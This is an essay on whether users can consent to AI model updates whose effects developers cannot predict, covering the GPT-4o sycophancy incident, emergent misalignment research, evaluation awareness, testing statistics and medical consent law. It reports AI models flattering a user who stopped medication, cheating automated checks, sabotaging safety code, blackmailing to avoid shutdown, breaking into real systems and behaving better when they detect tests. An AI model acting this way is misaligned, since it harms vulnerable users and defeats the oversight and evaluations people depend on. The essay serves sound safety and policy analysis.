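# Informed consent to AI model updates whose behavioral effects the developer cannot fully characterize

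## What is the problem with consenting to a model update?

Companies change the models behind AI chatbots while people are using them. A model update is any change to a deployed AI model, or to the instructions and settings around it, that can alter its outputs. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who has been told, and understands, what matters to the decision. Informed consent to an update is hard to obtain because the developer often cannot say in advance what the update will do.

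A well-documented example is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released in April 2025. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tailored its answers to please. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth, in a reply reprinted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the version on April 28.

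### How OpenAI made and tested the update

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Post-training then uses example answers and reward signals to shape how the model behaves. OpenAI has said that it first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The resulting personality emerges from the mix of signals and the weight of each one, and nobody writes it down as a rule.

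OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The April update combined candidate improvements to the use of feedback, memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations) and the freshness of its data, among others. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

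Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the model more sycophantic still, because users sometimes reward agreement. Memory worsened the problem in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* includes a comment from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky and doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

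Before release the new version went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The version was among a handful of candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety, according to the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.
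- A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users', favored it. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.
- In spot checks, which OpenAI staff call "vibe checks," experts talk to the model at length. Some of them reported that its behavior felt slightly off.

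Accounts differ on how specific that last warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, which staff called HH, too prone to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

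The accounts agree that OpenAI trusted good scores and satisfied test users over the subjective judgment of a few expert testers. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so the test was biased toward the fault the experts had noticed.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the replacement, a version from late March known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

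OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and its release notes contained little about the changes. Suppose it had asked users to agree to the update on April 25. An honest request could have mentioned a new reward signal and some unease among the testers. Few users could have worked out from this that ChatGPT might praise a person for stopping medication. They would have agreed to a description of the training without the information they needed about how the model would treat them.

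### How an update differs from a software patch

Programmers patch ordinary software by editing written instructions. Anyone with access to the code can compare the old and new versions and read the lines that differ. Reading them does not always reveal what the change will do, and large programs contain many faults that nobody noticed. But once a fault appears, an engineer can usually trace it to particular lines and correct only those.

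A language model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can list every number that changed between two versions but cannot tell from that list how the new version will answer a frightened patient. The developer also cannot assume that training will affect only the behavior it was meant to change, because in some experiments narrow training has altered behavior on unrelated tasks.

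OpenAI had to replace the whole model version to remove the sycophancy. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that sycophancy, once trained in, sits in the weights and cannot simply be switched off (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). The developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the company's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage, with "an AI personality bug" as the incident. The comparison fits the timeline better than the cause, because OpenAI could list factors that may have contributed but had no faulty line of code to identify.

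A developer can read some parts of an update in full and still misjudge their effects. The system prompt, for example, is plain text, and OpenAI could rewrite it within hours. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, said that the April version had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

Users may also object to a change that works as the developer planned. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Many users had become attached to the older model and complained that the new one had forgotten their rapport, according to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI could have described the main change beforehand, but users would still have disagreed about whether they wanted it.

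### Four states of knowledge

What a developer can fairly be expected to tell people depends on what it knew, or could have known, when it released the update. The definitions below apply to one effect of one update at release, so different definitions may apply to different effects of the same update.

- A withheld effect is one that the developer knows about and does not reveal to the people it concerns.
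- A discoverable effect is one that the developer does not know about, but would have found with a reasonable test.
- An unspecified effect is one about which the developer knows only that something may change. No reasonable test would have singled it out, although some method available at the time could have found it.
- An undiscoverable effect is one that no method available at the time could have found, at any cost.

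A test is reasonable here if its burden is proportionate to the likelihood and severity of the harm, given what specialists already know. People can disagree about which tests meet that standard, and the answer changes as testing improves.

The sycophancy of April 2025 was mainly a discoverable effect. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two sets of test questions that anyone could download. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process. Steven Adler, who once led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy."

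Such tests have since become routine. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 gives the model an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for its predecessor. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) states that each figure comes from about 4,000 automated investigations.

Adler himself questioned whether a test in April 2025 would have caught the problem. In *FIGS* (2026), a study of eight recent models, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply, so a test made of single questions can miss most of them. But first replies can be tested with little effort. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models by having another model count the points in each response for and against the user's initial leaning. The April version's sycophancy was also unusually blatant. Users complained right away, and the model encouraged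 one who proposed a deliberately absurd "soggy cereal cafe." Even a crude comparison with the previous version would probably have shown the difference.

Part of the case is closer to withholding information. If the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, people inside OpenAI had a name for the problem before launch, and whether "the developer" knew depends on whose knowledge counts. It is clearer that OpenAI knew about the fault in GG and kept serving that version. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. His post disclosed the fault, but a post on X is weak notice to hundreds of millions of people. Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had informed users, after the rollback, about the risks in the answers they had already received.

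A stranger example of an unspecified effect began with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 66.7% of them while producing only 2.5% of responses. No drop in a test score had revealed the habit, and a sensible developer would have had no reason to test for it. Word counts from both versions' answers would have contained the evidence, but no one knew to look for it. The habit was mostly harmless, but a misplaced reward could spread a worse one in the same way.

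It is hard to give an example of an undiscoverable effect, because one would have to show that every available method would have failed to find it. The most likely examples are effects that appear only when very many people use a model for a long time. OpenAI has described one way to look for them, which uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened as they talked. This method works only after release, because it needs real conversations. A long trial with volunteers might still find some of the same effects earlier, so a developer's claim that nothing could have revealed a problem deserves scrutiny. It is the most convenient of the four positions to claim, and the developer holds most of the records that could disprove it.

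### Consent, disclosure and product liability

Consent protects people's control over what happens to them by letting them decide before they face a risk. It requires that the developer can describe the risk well enough for them to weigh it, and that they can realistically refuse. Neither condition was met when OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI could not have described the update's effect on the model's behavior, and users got the new version by default. After rolling the update back, OpenAI proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some versions before launch. Those volunteers would be agreeing to help find the effects, and OpenAI could describe that task more easily than the effects themselves.

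Disclosure means sharing information without asking for agreement, as in changelogs and warnings. It protects everyone who relies on the product, including businesses that build on a model and doctors who use it. A developer can disclose before, during or after a release, and can correct mistakes later. Disclosure requires less knowledge than consent does, because a company can report what it changed, what it tested and what still worries its staff without knowing the outcome. Disclosure can also mislead. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes their main charge as the company having made unfounded claims of safety.

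Product liability law makes the producer or seller of a defective product compensate the people it injures. It applies after the harm, but the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to test beforehand. How much the maker's knowledge matters depends on the claim. In a failure-to-warn case, the injured person argues that the maker did not adequately warn of a risk, and courts commonly ask whether the maker knew or should have known of it. In a design-defect case, the injured person argues that the product was unacceptably unsafe regardless of any warnings. Some legal systems also allow a development risk defense, which frees the maker from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect.

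Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to argue that a developer knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knew of ChatGPT's dangers and made no effort to tell the public. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private suit over GPT-4o, also alleges knowledge and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI wrote those words after it had withdrawn the April update, so they are good evidence of what the company knew by the end of that month, but much weaker evidence of what it knew on the day of release.

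## Why can a developer not fully describe what an update changes?

A developer can usually list the data, reward signals and instructions that went into an update. Describing how the updated model will behave is harder, for four reasons. Training on a narrow task can change behavior far outside that task. Changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Tests cover only what someone thought to measure, and even a well-chosen test can miss rare behavior. Test results have also become harder to interpret, because recent models often recognize when they are being tested and some then behave differently.

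### Narrow training can change behavior broadly

Post-training covers far fewer situations than a model will encounter in use, so the model has to generalize from the training examples. Several patterns usually fit those examples, and the developer cannot choose which one the model applies to new situations.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with the values its developer intended. Some recommended dangerous acts,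 and others said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, about 6% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. This suggests that the model had extended a pattern closer to "an assistant that harms its user" than to "an assistant that writes bad code," although no example stated either. The team found the effect by accident and wrote that a mature science of alignment would be able to predict such results. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50% in the most affected models.

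*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports the same kind of effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

No developer would knowingly put such data into an update, so these experiments do not show that ordinary updates have similar effects. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) came closer to ordinary practice by using coding exercises from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat the automated checks that scored its work. It then began to misbehave elsewhere, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. The setup was partly artificial, because the researchers had first given the model information about how to cheat. Standard safety training afterward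 restored good behavior in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools.

Other training has carried over in ways the developer wanted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that place Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model can blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation. This cut the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such data it fell to about 1%.

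A dataset less similar to the test worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In its conversations, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit than the models trained on imitations of the test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

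Even so, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character, in this account, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who report the best of many attempts. They learned which dataset carried over by training models on each one and measuring the results, several of which surprised them.

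A developer that trains a model to correct one fault may get less change than it wanted, or much more, and it often cannot tell before training which will happen.

### Changes that are harmless alone can interact

All the changes in an update act on the same weights, so the effect of one can depend on the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward signal subtracts 2 points for a flattering answer. If one team adds a signal from user ratings that gives flattery 1 point, a flattering answer still loses 1 point overall. If another team instead reduces the main signal to 40% of its former weight, a flattering answer still loses 0.8 points. But if both changes are made, a flattering answer gains 0.2 points, and training makes flattery more common. In its early account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI described a similar weakening of the main signal.

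Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Ten changes form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, and each combination requires another trained model. Developers can test the combinations that look riskiest, but they need some idea of which changes are likely to interact.

An update's effect also depends on the model's earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models that later received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. A developer therefore cannot assume that a dataset will have the same effect on this year's model as it had on last year's.

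Customers add further combinations after release, because many businesses give the assistant their own instructions and name. In one test of sabotage in cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect the unfamiliar name weakened the link to the character that safety training had shaped. The developer may never see most of the names and instructions its customers use.

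### Tests measure only what someone chose to measure

In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It added tests for this behavior only after the break-ins. They include a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution, and they may catch the same fault in later versions.

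A gap in testing can also come from an assumption that is no longer true. According to Kutasov and colleagues, most of Anthropic's alignment training data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without software tools. This had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat, but it was not enough for models working as agents, which led to the blackmail problem. Adding tool descriptions to the training exercises substantially reduced the problem, even though the model did not need the tools to answer.

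Developers who train a model too closely on a test can also make that test a poorer guide to the model's behavior elsewhere. Training on imitations of the blackmail scenarios lowered the score on those scenarios but not the misalignment that separate audits measured.

### What updates did to a clinical model

Overall accuracy is the usual measure of whether a medical model has improved, but it can hide changes that matter to individual patients. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in a model that predicts dangerously high blood sugar. They used about 11,300 weekly glucose-monitor records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, drawn from four US datasets. The model had to identify high-risk weeks, defined as those with more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least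 three hours.

The model was a logistic regression, which combines weighted measurements into a probability. It is far simpler than a chatbot, and a specialist can read every weight. To imitate a developer that updates the model as new patients arrive, the researchers split each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch. They compared four policies: keeping the first model unchanged, retraining on the latest batch only, retraining on a random sample of past data, and retraining on all past data.

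They repeated the analysis with the patients divided by sex, age, caregiver's education and household income. The table gives the range of averages across these four analyses.

| Update policy | Accuracy (AUC) | Arbitrariness | Gap in high-risk weeks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.13–0.17 |
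| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.12–0.17 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-risk week above a randomly chosen low-risk one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Arbitrariness reflects how much predictions vary when the researchers retrain the model on random resamples of the same data. The last column shows fairness, measured as the difference between two groups in the share of high-risk weeks the model caught.

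Retraining on all past data gave the best combination of accuracy and stability. The unchanged model was less accurate than the models retrained on data from all past batches, and it had the largest gap in the table, between children of more and less educated caregivers. Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages support this for age, education and income when that policy is compared with the two that drew on all past batches, but for sex it had the smallest gap of the four policies.

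The researchers also counted flips, cases in which an update switched a prediction between high and low risk. Between consecutive versions, 0 to 7% of predictions flipped. Some flips correct an earlier mistake, but a family that sees a warning disappear cannot tell whether that change was a correction. Unstable predictions were more common among girls, older children and children from poorer or less educated households. By this measure, 5.4% of patients from lower-income households had unstable predictions, against 3.6% of those from higher-income households. These differences are modest, and each dataset contained fewer than 200 people. The differences did not always appear in the overall accuracy figures, so a developer that checked only accuracy could have missed them.

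It is less clear how many patients received inconsistent predictions. The researchers counted a patient's predictions as inconsistent if, at any stage, the estimated agreement between models retrained on resampled data fell below 75%. They report an average of 31.9% of patients in one place, but averages of about 9% to 17% for the separate groups. They also compared models with nearly equal accuracy, which disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. So a child's warning can depend partly on which of several similarly accurate models the developer happens to release.

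Language models add a further difficulty because the same version can answer the same question differently each time. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports ten identical runs of a clinical AI system making decisions such as how urgently a patient needs care. Two runs of the main model disagreed about 7% of the time, excluding one decision for which the system had no clear criteria. The rate varied eightfold between types of decision and more than ninefold across six models. If a hospital saw 5% of a system's answers change after an update, it could not conclude from that figure alone that the update caused the change.

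### Rare behavior escapes practical samples

Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 independent tests on a new version and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

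By the statistical rule of three, if 10,000 tests produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. If people then hold 100 million conversations with the model, that limit allows up to 30,000 failures. The actual number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot establish that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million tests with no failures.

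A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would occur about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations.

Detecting that an update has made a rare failure more common is harder still. If an update doubled a failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a developer who ran 10,000 tests of each version would expect one failure from the old version and two from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual significance level, the developer would need about 235,000 tests of each version.

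The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a zero of this kind when it checked whether Claude models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The newer Opus looks better than the older one, but how precisely we can estimate the difference depends on the number of cases. If AISI had tested 300, a true rate of 1% would still be compatible with the result.

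The rule of three also assumes that each test is an independent draw from the conversations the model will have in real use, which is rarely true of language model tests. Test questions are often variations on a few templates. In the worst case, 10,000 questions built from 100 templates provide little more information than 100 independent tests, and the limit rises to 3%. Real conversations can also run much longer than test ones and involve people in distress, unusual languages or instructions from a customer's own software. If a failure arises mainly under such conditions, its absence from the tests sets no useful limit on how often users will encounter it.

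Grading introduces another source of error. Developers often use a second model to grade the answers because there are too many for people to read. If that model misses half of the failures, detecting no failures in 10,000 tests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, instead of 3.

To create an extreme case, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular tag. About half of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned when the tag was present, but almost none were when it was absent. More tests without the tag would not have helped a developer who did not know about it to discover this behavior.

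### Models often recognize a test

A test predicts real use only if the model behaves similarly in both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

A model may suspect it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic therefore also uses tools that inspect a model's internal activity, and checks whether signs of test awareness are connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that by this measure, awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic noted in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that models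 do not always put such awareness into words, so a search of their written reasoning will undercount it.

The size of the effect on behavior is harder to establish, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of it. A small experiment suggests that it can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it often solved by cheating. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative because the work took a couple of days and used a single environment.

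Recognizable tests especially distort comparisons between versions. With the added line, Fable 5.2 appears to cheat about one-eighth as often as its predecessor. Without it, the new version cheats about 60% as often. Both figures show an improvement, but a developer that relied on a recognizable test would greatly overstate it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a similar problem with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scored an apparently perfect 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but it had become much better at recognizing those tests.

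Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI character might. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. A developer therefore cannot correct its test results by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

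More realistic tests can make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the work of an AI research assistant inside a leading laboratory. The four models they studied, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than chance at telling these simulations from records of real use. All four are older than the models that now show the highest awareness of being tested, so it is uncertain whether the same simulations would work on those newer models.

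### What developers can predict

Much of an update's effect is common enough to measure. A failure that occurs in 1% of relevant conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent tests. Developers can also measure average changes in coding ability, medical knowledge or tone fairly precisely if they use suitable questions and account for variation between runs. The difficulties above mainly concern behavior that is rare, unexpected or limited to conditions the tests don't cover.

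Developers can also predict a good deal about faults they already know. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to devise training methods against ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the faults significantly while largely preserving the model's general ability. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The approach suits these faults because public benchmarks for them already exist.

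A developer can foresee some risks without knowing their exact form. The experiments on narrow training give a developer that discovers cheating during training good reason to look for misbehavior elsewhere. A company that retrains a clinical model can expect some patients' predictions to flip, and can count the flips on old records before release. It could then tell a hospital that about 5% of predictions will change, which groups those changes affect most, and which kinds of patient the records do not cover. It still could not say what the new version will do for every future patient.

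## Can a patient or research subject consent to unknown risks?

Doctors have long offered treatments with unknown effects, and the law allows patients to accept them. A patient can't weigh a risk that no one has identified, but can weigh the fact that the list of known risks is incomplete if the doctor says so. Research rules also require researchers to tell subjects about later discoveries and to let them leave the study. A person might agree to an AI model's updates on similar terms, although many people who depend on AI could not easily stop using it.

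### What a doctor has to disclose

Besides being voluntary and informed, consent must come from someone who is competent to decide. Most lawsuits concern the information. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, lists what a US patient must prove:

- The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the legal standard required the doctor to disclose.
- That risk then caused harm.
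- The patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would have decided differently after hearing about it.
- No exception, such as an emergency, excused the doctor's silence.

US states divide roughly evenly between two standards for what a doctor must disclose. The older one, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would in similar circumstances. The other requires them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know.

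The best-known statement of the patient-based standard is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain, had spinal surgery. The next day he fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. His surgeon testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis even without a fall. He had not told Canterbury about this risk, and he thought it was bad practice to mention it because it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. The court ordered a new trial. It held that medical custom could not set the limits of the duty to disclose, since doctors alone would then decide what to tell patients. A doctor must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find significant.

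The UK Supreme Court took a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Because Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not warn her, believing that most women who heard of the risk would choose a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The complication occurred, and her son was born with serious disabilities. The court found in her favor. Its test, which UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reproduces, also covers risks that the doctor should realize this particular patient would care about. The barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn (2016) noted in its summary of the case that a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk is material.

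### Why both tests need a risk that someone can name

Under the doctor-based test, a court compares what the doctor said with what colleagues would have said, and colleagues cannot disclose a danger that the profession has not recognized. North Carolina's model jury instruction, the UNC School of Government's *Medical Negligence*, refers to the "usual and most frequent risks" that other providers in similar communities recognize.

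The patient-based test has the same limitation for a different reason. How much a reasonable person cares about a risk depends on what the harm is and how likely it is. Canterbury could have weighed a 1% chance of paralysis against his back pain, but not an unknown chance of an unknown injury. The test also covers only what the doctor knows or should know. To win the lawsuit, the patient must show that the undisclosed risk caused the injury, which again assumes a particular risk.

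These tests therefore work well when a doctor or developer withholds a known effect. The words "should know" extend them to many effects that reasonable testing would have found. These tests offer little help with an effect that reasonable testing would not have singled out.

A doctor can still know that a treatment has not been studied well, and can tell the patient so. A reasonable patient may care a great deal that the medical team has tried an operation only once. The patient-based test can therefore require a doctor to disclose that a treatment's effects are not well known, even when it cannot require the doctor to disclose the unknown effects themselves. The North Carolina Court of Appeals reached the same result under a statute based largely on doctors' usual practice.

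### Experimental treatment

In that case, *Estrada v. Jaques* (1984), Michael Estrada developed a weak spot in a leg artery after being shot in the knee. His doctors described conventional surgery and a newer procedure in which radiologists would block the artery with a small steel coil. Estrada chose the coil. His lower leg then received too little blood, and surgeons amputated it the next day. The doctors' knowledge of the risks of using coils in such arteries came from one medical article and one radiologist, who had apparently done a single earlier operation.

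The statute required doctors to explain a treatment's usual and most frequent risks, but nobody yet knew what those were for this procedure. The court held that doctors offering an experimental treatment must say that it is experimental, describe its most likely risks, known or projected, and admit their uncertainty about them. It allowed the claim against the surgeons to continue, without finding them liable.

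The surgeons had fully explained the dangers of conventional surgery but had said only that the coil might not work. As a result, the option with less evidence looked safer. A hospital could make the same mistake with AI if it judged a new version safer than the old model because its list of known faults was much shorter, when users had spent two years documenting the old model's faults.

A person who was warned about unknown risks may still receive no compensation if injured. In *Whitlock v. Duke University* (1986), heard in the US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, Leonard Whitlock alleged that a simulated dive had caused him permanent brain damage. Whitlock, an experienced diver, had volunteered for the dive to a record 2,250 feet in a pressure chamber. Duke's consent form listed death and disability from decompression among the risks and added that there might be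 unknown ones. The form ruled out compensation unless negligence caused the injury.

The court held that researchers whose experiments offer no treatment owe their subjects fuller disclosure than doctors owe patients, but only of reasonably foreseeable risks. The lead researcher testified that about 240 earlier deep dives had produced no evidence of such an injury. Whitlock's side submitted no expert evidence to rebut this, and he lost. He said that he had asked beforehand about problems two earlier divers had experienced, and that another diver had attributed them to stress and personal difficulties. Early signs of an unknown risk can often be explained as harmless, so it helps if someone independent of the experiment examines them.

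Because Whitlock already knew that decompression could damage the brain, the court did not decide whether Duke's form would have been adequate for someone who knew less. It also refused to hold Duke liable without fault. It thought the legislature should decide whether an informed volunteer or society should bear such losses.

### Research rules and biobanks

US research rules surround the warning about unknown risks with other protections. Section 46.116 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks. When appropriate, they must also state that a procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable." Several other provisions make it more reasonable to accept those risks:

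- When appropriate, researchers must promise to pass on significant new findings that may affect a participant's willingness to continue.
- Participants may leave at any time without a penalty or the loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled.
- If the research involves more than minimal risk, researchers must explain whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries.
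- A consent form may not release anyone from liability for negligence.

The rules apply to research that the federal government conducts or supports. They generally do not cover a company that uses its own money to test an update on its own customers, but they show what a fair request to accept unknown risks might include.

Biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data, have a related problem because nobody knows what studies scientists will propose in ten years. US research rules address this with broad consent, which HHS, the US health department, describes as a substitute for traditional informed consent in certain circumstances. Donors agree to types of research instead of particular studies. Researchers must describe these types clearly enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the research that follows. If donors won't receive details of each study, researchers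 must tell them so, and tell them that they might have refused some of those studies. The consent may cover storage and use for an indefinite period.

Broad consent is a weaker precedent for AI updates than it may seem. A new study of a stored sample has no further physical effect on the donor. The main risks are that it could compromise the donor's privacy or serve a purpose the donor would object to. But a new version of a model that advises the donor's doctor could change the donor's treatment. The US rules allow broad consent only for stored information and samples, so a researcher who wants to try a new treatment on the same donor normally needs ordinary consent.

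Some biobanks use dynamic consent, in which donors learn of proposed studies through an online account and can change their choices over time. This lets donors decide when more is known, but frequent requests may lead them to stop reading. Dynamic consent also requires an organization to be able to respect a refusal. A biobank can do so by leaving a person's sample out of a study, but a company that runs a single model for everyone can leave a user out of an update only by keeping the old version available.

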